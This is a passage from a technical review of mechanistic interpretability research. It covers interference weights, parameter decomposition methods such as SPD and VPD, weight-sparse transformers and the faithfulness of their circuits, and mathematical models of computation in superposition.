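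They did not find such a basis, so this remains a conjecture. It fits their results, because interference weights alone can't account for tens of millions of weights that lower the loss. Researchers could also use the measurements to recognise a better basis. In a good basis, the great majority of weights would be ineffective or harmful, and the few helpful ones would be enough to reproduce the model's predictions.

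One candidate is the model's own neurons, which several research teams reconsidered in late 2026. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* built replacement models from only the most active neurons, with a single trained matrix to correct their combined output. These replacements matched the original models' predictions better than transcoders did, but reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Transcoders were much better than neurons at representing very specific concepts. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase about 76 per cent of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the best neuron almost never did.

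Neurons also appear to have clearer roles than researchers had assumed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would make it easier to identify what a connection between distant layers carries.

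In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report a result similar to the pruning results. They set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. But they chose the weakest activations afresh for each input, so a neuron silenced on one input could be essential on another. The result therefore shows that few neurons matter at a time, but leaves open how many connections a description of the whole model would need. Neurons also pass information through the residual stream, so the connections between them can contain interference too.

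### From one layer to a large model

The one-layer model has a single MLP layer, so none of the six families connects one transcoder feature to another. A global circuit in a large model would consist mostly of such connections, often across many layers. Larger models also use normalization, so the effect of a virtual weight depends partly on the input.

Several of the transcoder's features have more than one meaning, and the four attention heads probably do too. A better transcoder might reduce the number of helpful weights even if the approach stayed the same. The transcoder's flaws therefore affect the estimate of how many weights a readable description needs, but not the case of "IN" and "utions", which involves only tokens.

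Both measures also treat each weight separately, so they can miss how weights work together. For example, the two position inputs to the newline feature only make sense as a pair. Researchers also cannot check a score by deleting the weight from the original transformer, because a virtual weight is a product of matrices, and changing those matrices would alter thousands of other virtual weights. Even with a small set of helpful weights, researchers would still have more to explain, because output tokens compete for probability and the paths to them interact.

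Like co-activation scores, both measures depend on the text researchers use to calculate them, so a weight in the least effective 70 per cent could still matter in rare situations.

Neither measure is practical for all the weights of a leading model. Effectiveness is easy to calculate for weights that lead directly to output tokens, so researchers could use it for those weights in larger models. For connections between features, they would probably need substitutes that take less computation, such as TWERA. Olah and colleagues had already suggested checking these substitutes by measuring the true effect on the loss for a small number of weights in a large model and seeing whether their scores agree with it.

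## Does splitting up the weights work better than splitting up the activations?

If tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for describing a network's computation, researchers can look for better ones in the weights. In parameter decomposition, they write a network's weights as a sum of simpler parts, called parameter components, and look for a sum in which only a few components are necessary on any given input. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of a model that stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If a few components hold that fact, removing them should not change the model's output on an unrelated prompt.

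Autoencoders and transcoders describe activations, and they may divide up information differently than the network does or replace its steps with different ones. Parameter components avoid one source of this problem. They are parts of the network's own weights, so any combination of them is still a network with the same architecture.

### Three aims

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) aims to split the weights into components that are faithful, minimal and simple. Faithful here means only that the components add up to the original weights. Minimal means that the network needs as few of them as possible on each input. Simple means that each one involves few matrices and few independent directions.

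Each aim rules out useless ways of splitting the weights that the others would allow. Treating the whole network as one component is faithful and minimal, since the network never needs more than one component, but that component isn't simple. Treating every weight as its own component is faithful and simple, but it isn't minimal, because the network would need a huge number of components on every input.

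The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in early 2025. Each of its components is a set of weights as large as the network's own. On each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones and runs the network with only those. Training adjusts the components until the reduced network gives the right output and all the components add up to the original weights, while a penalty keeps each component simple.

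APD worked on toy models but had three weaknesses. Each component took as much memory as the whole network. Researchers had to choose in advance how many components to keep per input, which they wouldn't know for a real model. APD also relied on gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component, and these estimates are often poor.

### Random ablations

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) dealt with all three. It splits each weight matrix W into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

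W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads one direction, V, and writes one direction, U. If the inner product of V and the incoming activations is 3, the subcomponent writes 3 × U. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but each of its subcomponents can be stored as 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can represent mechanisms in superposition.

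SPD also replaces the gradient estimates and the fixed number of components with a small trained network. For each subcomponent and input, this network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask:

mask = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. Training penalises high values of g, but it also penalises any change in the network's output, so g should stay high only where removing the subcomponent would do harm.

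Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested SPD on the toy model that stores five features as a pentagon. Of the 20 subcomponents they allowed, five matched the five feature directions almost perfectly, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

Another toy model computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. SPD found 100 subcomponents in the matrix leading into the neurons, one for each function. In the matrix leading out, it found 50 subcomponents that the model always uses together, so they form one large component. APD had split that matrix into about 100 parts, one per function. The researchers now think that split, though it looked sensible, was a mistake caused by a badly chosen number of components.

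Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD to transformers by giving the importance network input from other tokens. In a toy model, they recovered an induction head's two-step mechanism. They also decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing a few of the resulting directions in the first MLP layer made the model much less likely to predict the right sport.

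### Choosing the worst ablations

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (abbreviated VPD in the paper). Its main change is a stricter test of whether the network needs a subcomponent.

Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that removes all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents at once could discard the pair, even though removing only one would change the output by 5. VPD counts subcomponents as unneeded only if researchers can remove any combination of them, fully or partly, without changing the output.

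Without this rule, a decomposition could be a lookup table, with a separate made-up component for each training input that gives the right output for that input and is marked as unneeded for all others. If researchers always switched the unneeded components fully off, the outputs would be perfect, but the components would reveal nothing about how the network works. Switching some of them partly back on would expose the problem by disrupting the outputs.

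SPD already used this rule, but tested it only with random masks, which rarely produce the worst case. Suppose the output breaks only when ten particular subcomponents are almost fully off and ten others are almost fully on. If "almost" means within the last tenth of a mask's range, a random draw will produce that combination once in 10²⁰ attempts on average. VPD adds an optimiser that adjusts the masks to make the output as wrong as possible. Training then changes the subcomponents and their importance values to keep the output accurate under both these masks and random ones.

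VPD also adds a leftover component for each matrix, equal to the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The leftover always has an importance of 0, so the network has to work without it.

The second main change concerns simplicity. Two unrelated mechanisms that write in the same direction add up to another rank-one matrix, so a single subcomponent can contain both. VPD discourages this with a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent matters:

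penalty = s × log₂(1 + s)

Here s is roughly the number of tokens on which a subcomponent matters. One subcomponent that matters on 512 tokens has a penalty of about 4,609, while two subcomponents that each matter on 256 tokens have a combined penalty of about 4,099. Splitting two mechanisms into separate subcomponents therefore lowers the penalty if the model uses them on different tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues settled on this formula largely by trial and error, and say that the field lacks a general measure of how simple a component is.

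### Results on a small language model

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings, and decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, and the decomposition used 9,972 of them. On average, the model needed 205 of these at each token position.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports the loss with different masks, leaving out the leftover components. It also gives the share of the original model's training that would have produced the same loss:

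| Masks | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 per cent |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82 per cent |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27 per cent |
| Importance values as masks | 2.99 | 9 per cent |

The subcomponents together reproduce the model well, but the few that count as important on each input reproduce it only about as well as a model a tenth of the way through its training.

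When an optimiser searched for adversarial masks, the predictions diverged from the original model's by 0.83 nats after 20 steps and by 40 nats after 320. So masking some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents still ruins the output. The researchers want a more robust decomposition, though they don't think perfect robustness is the right goal.

For a given number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer's output. When all the methods trained on the same objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, although it did better than the transcoders on objectives it hadn't trained on.

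To compare the interpretability of VPD's subcomponents and ordinary transcoder features, the researchers showed a language model several passages on which a unit was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as the transcoder features once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, so the case for VPD doesn't rest on its units being easier to interpret.

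VPD has a clearer advantage in finding a stable number of units. A larger transcoder tends to split one feature into several narrower ones, so the number of features depends partly on the size the researcher chooses. When the researchers gave VPD between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number it used stayed about the same. VPD doesn't keep extra fragments of a mechanism, because its masks sometimes switch unneeded fragments back on, which distorts the output.

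VPD doesn't find the same subcomponents every time, even though the number is stable. The best-matching directions in two decompositions of this model, run from different random starting points, had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. This makes it harder to treat any one decomposition as the model's true list of mechanisms.

### Attention across several heads

VPD treats attention matrices like any other matrices, so it doesn't assume that each attention head is a separate unit. Most of the query and key subcomponents in the model's second layer span several heads.

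One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in that layer matter on more than 96 per cent of tokens. Together they make several heads attend to recent tokens, especially the previous one. Of the query subcomponents the researchers removed, this was the only one whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Studying one head at a time would have made this single mechanism look like several partial ones.

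Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". It responds strongly to most of them, but usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "there is". This is because it affects attention only when a matching key subcomponent is active at an earlier token, and the two key subcomponents it matches best respond to those words. In "she is", it is active but makes little difference.

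### Six subcomponents or 150

The researchers also drew attribution graphs with subcomponents as the nodes. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction, first with adversarial masks and then without them.

Without adversarial masks, only six subcomponents were needed to predict "her". Four carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through an attention layer, and the other two detect the verb "lost" and promote pronouns. With only these six switched on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, so they seem to give a complete and very simple explanation.

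But when the optimiser chose how far to switch the omitted subcomponents back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The graph found with adversarial masks had 150 subcomponents and kept the probability at 0.443. The researchers conclude that the six subcomponents can produce the answer but don't suppress other pathways that would predict something else. They suspect that many circuits in earlier research are incomplete in the same way, because that research rarely used adversarial masks. They traced only the main pathways in the larger graph.

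The researchers estimate the edges of these graphs from gradients, so each edge holds only for the prompt it was computed on, as in sparse feature circuits. They have preliminary evidence that subcomponents interact through the MLP neurons more simply than they could have.

As a further test, the researchers edited the model by hand. They found a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon and changed its write direction to promote the letter "o", after which the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. However, ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with fewer side effects, and the researchers had picked a behaviour that seemed easy to isolate.

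### Decomposing part of a model

VPD takes a lot of computation. Based on its published dimensions, the importance network alone has roughly half a billion weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the computation by recovering only the subcomponents that a model uses on chosen inputs.

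When ordinary parameter decomposition is trained on only a few inputs, removing a subcomponent can have unpredictable effects on other text. Those few inputs use only some of the possible directions in the activations, so training doesn't constrain the subcomponents in the other directions. Targeted decomposition therefore trains on the chosen inputs and on general text at the same time. A large leftover component holds everything that isn't split up. It stays fully on for general text, but the optimiser can remove any amount of it on the chosen inputs, so the subcomponents must be able to handle those inputs without it.

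On the same four-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey recovered the parts that process CSS, the code that styles web pages. This took about 7 per cent of the computation needed for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these subcomponents behaved fairly similarly to the original on CSS but failed on English and other programming languages.

They then studied a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", two very common lines of Python. When they removed the subcomponents specific to these lines, the model lost both completions but behaved almost identically on other text. Next they chose two pairs of subcomponents, each with one for the numpy line and one for the pandas line, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model now completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". This is good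 evidence that the subcomponents correspond to real mechanisms, because the training objective doesn't include such swaps. But memorised lines of code are an easy case, and the 12-layer model is still tiny, whereas researchers have already used transcoders to trace circuits in commercial models.

### Interference between components

Parameter decomposition doesn't remove interference weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* notes that the components of a parameter decomposition also have virtual weights, because they communicate through the residual stream. In the four-layer model, each of the 9,972 subcomponents either reads from or writes to the 768-dimensional residual stream, so their directions in it can't all be at right angles to each other.

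SPD recovers all five of the pentagon's directions, but even this perfect decomposition leaves the interference weights between them unchanged, because the subcomponents must add up to the original weights. When only feature 1 is active, the other four subcomponents aren't needed, and removing them also removes the interference. But a table of connections covering every input would still contain it.

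Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that superposition makes subcomponents interact in more ways than matter to the output. Their importance values filter out the extra interactions one input at a time, much as an attribution graph does by leaving out inactive features. For a global circuit, researchers would still have to decide which virtual weights are real. They could use the same measures of effectiveness and helpfulness. Parameter components would be the better units if far fewer of their connections were helpful.

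Interference also makes the adversarial test harder to interpret. Suppose 100 unused circuits each add 0.1 or −0.1 to an output at random. The contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total that is typically about 1 in size. An optimiser that removed the 50 or so negative ones would raise the total to about 5 and could change the answer, even though the model wasn't using any of these circuits. A perfectly robust decomposition would have to count them all as important.

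When the researchers evaluate a decomposition, they make the optimiser use one set of masks for a whole batch of inputs, so it can't tailor the masks to the chance interference on each one. Flaws that affect many inputs should still show up. The researchers say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

This solution can't be used when explaining a single prompt. The six-part graph is too small, but the 150-subcomponent graph for "her" could be too big. Some of its subcomponents may be there only because the optimiser exploited interference on that prompt.

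### One weight for two features

Olah and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Parameter decomposition assumes that a network's weights are a sum of parts that belong to different mechanisms, but two mechanisms may share a weight that isn't the sum of their contributions.

Suppose a network has to double two features that are rarely active together, and has only one dimension in which to store them. It can store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one:

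h = x₁ − x₂

Multiplying h by 2 doubles both features, and a ReLU at each output can then separate them. Each feature needs a weight of 2, and the correct weight for the network is also 2, whereas adding the two requirements would give 4. In this case, the requirements combine more like a maximum than a sum.

A defender of parameter decomposition can reply that this network has only one mechanism, which doubles whatever is in that dimension. The method would also find one mechanism, because if it split the weight of 2 into two parts of 1, the network would need both parts whenever either feature was active, which is less minimal than needing a single part. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes a similar case in which five features pass unchanged through a two-dimensional layer. SPD finds two shared subcomponents for that layer instead of five separate ones, and its developers regard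 this as correct.

Olah and colleagues anticipate this reply and accept that it is tempting when the sharing is perfect. They think it is less natural when features overlap at other angles, because the features' connections then share weights only partly and need different values. They consider their toy model of a random circuit such a case. In that model, a component serving several connections would no longer have a simple description like "double this", and components for separate connections might not add up to the network's weights.

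## Can networks be trained so that their connections are readable?

Parameter decomposition and transcoders start from a finished network that was not trained to be readable. Researchers can instead change the training so that tangled connections are less likely to form. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which most weights are exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*).

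### Holding most weights at zero

The models are transformers trained on Python code, most of them with eight layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. Training starts with dense weights. After each update, the researchers keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. During the first half of training, they gradually reduce the fraction kept, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allow only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.

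A model with so few weights can't easily spread a concept over many neurons or residual channels (the individual dimensions of the residual stream), because every later neuron that used the concept would need a weight for each of them. Training therefore tends to give a concept its own neuron or channel.

Sparse weights also eliminate most virtual weights. Suppose one neuron writes to four channels out of 2,048 and a later neuron reads from four, all chosen at random. The chance that they share a channel is about 0.8 per cent, so more than 99 per cent of the virtual weights between such neurons would be exactly zero. In a dense model, nearly every pair of neurons has a nonzero virtual weight.

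### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node in the model an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. A node that is switched off stays at its average value over the training text, whatever the input. The researchers then trained the switches to minimise

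task loss + constant × number of nodes left on

The switches are the same for every prompt and token, so the result, unlike an attribution graph, is one circuit for the whole task.

The researchers compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

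One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first MLP layer, one neuron has a positive value at an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to attend to the opening mark and the second to copy its type, and then promotes the matching closing mark.

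The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which are in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think they could have understood the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Doing so would be a step towards reading a global circuit directly from the weights.

A harder task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If the threshold is 0.15, one opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, which is below it, and two give 0.2, which is above it. But two opening brackets in 20 tokens also average 0.1, so the model will probably make the mistake of closing a nested list of that length with only one bracket.

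The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the full model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. These are strong tests because the circuit predicted errors on inputs unlike those used to find it. However, the circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt they could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

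### The cost of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't efficiently skip zeros scattered through a matrix. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they don't think sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones. Developers are therefore unlikely to train leading models this way.

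Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off. When the researchers widened a model but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it made better predictions and had smaller circuits. They have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still called this a challenge in November 2026. Even in existing models, some concepts are spread over several nodes that also do other things, especially in circuits for more complex tasks.

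Another option is to make the activations sparse and leave the weights dense. *Sparse Transformer* trains a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, and lets only the eight most active ones fire at each token. A language model given descriptions of these neurons could tell which passages activated them 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction. But all 8,192 neurons in a layer read from and write to a 256-dimensional residual stream, so their connections are still subject to interference.

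### Small circuits that mislead

Sparse weights don't guarantee that an extracted circuit is faithful to the model's mechanism. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the main result. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then tested whether the circuits matched what the models were doing.

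One test used a nonsensical task in which the model had to output "when" after "when rita went to the woods," and "is" after the same words with a male name. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about ten nodes. Pruning can therefore assemble a circuit for something the model doesn't do, if it has enough nodes to choose from.

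Other circuits performed a real task, but not in the way the full model did. In the full model, an attention head attended strongly to the name in the sentence. In the pruned model, the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining nodes were almost inactive except on names. Some nodes also changed their meaning, including one that distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full model.

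The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people in the pruning examples were always of opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss. Many of these found only the second rule, which fails when both people have the same gender. The original model was right on 81 per cent of same-gender sentences, so it must have been using something closer to the correct rule.

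Normalisation explains part of the problem. Removing most of the nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step then scales up what is left, turning a weak push towards the right answer into a strong one. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their original values, circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one.

Unlike Gao and colleagues, Drori set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that using average values would have been more faithful, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes. One commenter was surprised that zeroing gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite. Another, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen similar failures there and recommended the same remedy, letting an optimiser switch some of the removed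 nodes back on.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. In one test, researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant node's value with values it takes on other inputs, which disturbs the model more than using a constant average does. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but draws no conclusion about sparse training. The bracket circuit supports this distinction, since it led to a correct prediction of how the full model would fail. Still, the 16-fold reduction comes from comparing circuits found by pruning, and nobody yet knows whether it would hold under a stricter method.

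### What individual weights do

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying the weights one at a time. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single MLP weights from four models and recorded where in a text the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs for each weight, each a guess at which tokens the weight matters for.

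To score a guess, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the program said it mattered, and measured how much of the original effect came back. They called this recovery. They also did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the program said it didn't matter, and called the result the inverse:

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

One weight in the OpenAI model matters at the words "import" and "from". Restoring it only at those words brought back its whole effect, and restoring it everywhere else brought back none, so the score is 1. A guess had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all tokens. The researchers then tested it on ten new samples of text and counted it only if it reliably passed:

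| Model | Share of sampled nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15 per cent |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6 per cent |
| Drori's dense model, trained on stories | 1.5 per cent |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 0.4 per cent |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. In a less strict version of the test, changing the language model that wrote the guesses moved the percentages by up to about 30 points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

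The method can also reveal differences that a neuron's activations don't show. One neuron in the OpenAI model seems from its activations to simply detect numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and their descriptions list single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers separately.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most of the sparse models' weights can be explained, but they count the zeros, which need no explanation. About 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the test. Some of them may have a clear role that the programs couldn't express, because the programs mostly checked one token or its immediate neighbours. Even a successful description shows only where a weight matters, not what it contributes there, so researchers would still have to work out how the weights combine.

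### Approximating an existing network

All these results concern new models built to be readable. Most people want to understand models that already exist, so Gao and colleagues also coupled a sparse model to a dense one. Before every attention and MLP layer, they added "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They trained the bridges to translate accurately and to produce good predictions when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

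In a test on a four-layer dense model, the researchers found the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that the two models represent some of the same things, but they are weaker evidence that the models compute them by the same steps.

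Drori's *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025) describes an earlier attempt that leaves the original network alone and puts the sparsity into the transcoder's connections. Each virtual weight Vᵢⱼ gets a switch mᵢⱼ, which is either 1 or 0. The strength of a later feature then depends only on the earlier features still connected to it:

strength of feature j = f(m₁ⱼV₁ⱼa₁ + m₂ⱼV₂ⱼa₂ + …)

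Here aᵢ is the strength of earlier feature i, and f is the activation function. Training penalises the number of open switches and errors in reconstructing the original network's activations. It also penalises differences between this sparse version and the same transcoders run in the ordinary way, on the network's real activations. This should make it less likely that the sparse version uses a different mechanism from the original network, although even ordinary cross-layer transcoders can skip steps.

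The switches are the same for every input, so the remaining connections could form a global circuit. Interference weights that don't improve the reconstruction should disappear. Unlike a filter based on co-activation, the method can also keep a negative weight that prevents a feature from becoming active.

Drori tried this on Pythia-70M and examined a version in which a typical feature had about 100 incoming connections. Many made sense. For example, a feature for biographies received input from features for words such as "university" and "faculty". But a feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169 incoming connections, most of them from features that seemed to detect "of" in different contexts. The transcoder had split one useful direction into many, and switching off connections couldn't merge them. Many other features were never active, which made the reconstruction worse. Drori doubted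 that the result gave much more insight than ranking ordinary virtual weights by size, but had not compared the two.

The replacement is also incomplete. It takes its attention patterns from the original model, and every feature still receives direct, unfiltered input from the token embeddings. Memory is another obstacle, since connecting two sets of a million features would need a trillion switches. Drori suggests considering only pairs of features that are often active together, but this would again exclude many inhibitory connections.

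Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work directly on the original weights and don't train a separate network. They approximate each weight matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Replacing one MLP matrix at a time took less than 1 per cent of the data that transcoders and parameter decomposition needed for the same accuracy. The resulting circuits also usually needed fewer connections to perform a task equally well. The method worked on a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, which is far larger than any weight-sparse model. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once required retraining the nonzero values to stop errors from building up.

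This makes sparse connections practical in an existing model, but the units still connect to the original neurons and residual channels. Ordinary training doesn't encourage each of these to represent one concept, as weight-sparse training does, so a unit with only a few connections may still be hard to interpret.

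## Is interference only noise?

Filtering out interference weights makes sense only if what remains is simpler. In the usual account, a small network approximates a much larger one that has a separate neuron for every feature and few connections between neurons. Training compresses the large network into fewer dimensions, and interference weights are a harmful side effect, so removing them should reveal a sparse circuit. This account may be incomplete, because the one-layer language model still had tens of millions of helpful connections.

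### How a small network can imitate a large one

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that this kind of imitation is possible. Their main example is the universal-AND problem. A network receives m inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to report for every pair whether both are 1. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, which calculates

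ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

With 100 inputs, this takes 4,950 neurons.

Far fewer neurons can be enough when m is large and only a few inputs are active at a time. Hänni and colleagues let each neuron read a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of them are active. To compute the AND of one pair, they average all the neurons that read both inputs. Suppose 100 neurons read inputs 1 and 2, and three of them also read input 7. If inputs 1 and 7 are active but input 2 isn't, those three neurons wrongly output 1, and the average is 0.03 instead of 0. Each neuron helps compute many ANDs, and averaging keeps the interference small.

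This fits the picture of a large, sparse circuit inside a narrow network, but the proof concerns extremely large networks. Shi and colleagues point out that in one version, the width grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. For a million inputs, that factor alone is about 25 billion.

### Storing features and computing with them

Computing new features takes much more room than storing existing ones. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a single architecture that can compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs, with its parameters determining which list. Different lists need different parameters. Since m′ outputs can come in m′! different orders, the parameters must contain at least

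log₂(m′!) bits, which grows like m′ log m′

If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of square layers, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′). This holds even if only two inputs are ever active at once, and a longer proof extends it to networks that make some errors. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to this limit.

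If only a few of m′ features are active at a time, the number of dimensions needed to store them can grow only in proportion to log m′. Going from 1 million features to 2 million then raises the width needed to store them by only about 5 per cent, but it raises the minimum width needed to compute them by about 45 per cent.

The limit applies to an architecture that can compute every list. A network built for one particular list can be smaller, so the limit doesn't determine how many features a given language model computes. But it suggests that the number of weights limits the size of the sparse circuit a network can imitate, even if the network could store exponentially many features.

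### A network that learned a dense circuit

These proofs don't show which circuits training finds. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, July 2025) reports training a small network on the universal-AND problem. In the main experiment, the network had 100 inputs, exactly three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons. A separate output layer read the ANDs from the neurons. The network learned a dense circuit in which every neuron contributed to every output.

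Each neuron uses only two different input weights, one positive and one negative. Typical values are 0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, they give these values:

| Active inputs | A: both weights positive | B1: only the first positive | B2: only the second positive | C: both negative | 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) |
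|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the correct answer. Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, but the output layer averages over all 1,000. Newgas estimates that with s active inputs and d neurons, the variance of the error is proportional to s²/d. When s is small enough, this variance is lower than that of the sparse construction by Hänni and colleagues. The training also penalised large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many neurons. The network did not separate the ANDs even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own.

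A researcher who pruned this network to find a small circuit for one AND would remove parts of the mechanism, because each neuron reduces the noise a little. The computation is still sparse if we describe it in terms of features, since each output depends on only two inputs. This is a bigger problem for methods that look for a few important neurons or weights than for transcoders, which could in principle give each AND its own feature. But that description would leave out how the network computes the answer.

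Newgas's network is also unusually simple, because its inputs and outputs are not in superposition. It learned other solutions when about ten or more inputs were active. A different training objective can favour sparser circuits. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment from *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. When trained to minimise the squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. When trained to minimise the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more, it handled all of them. Each feature then used only five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern to another feature's neurons, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

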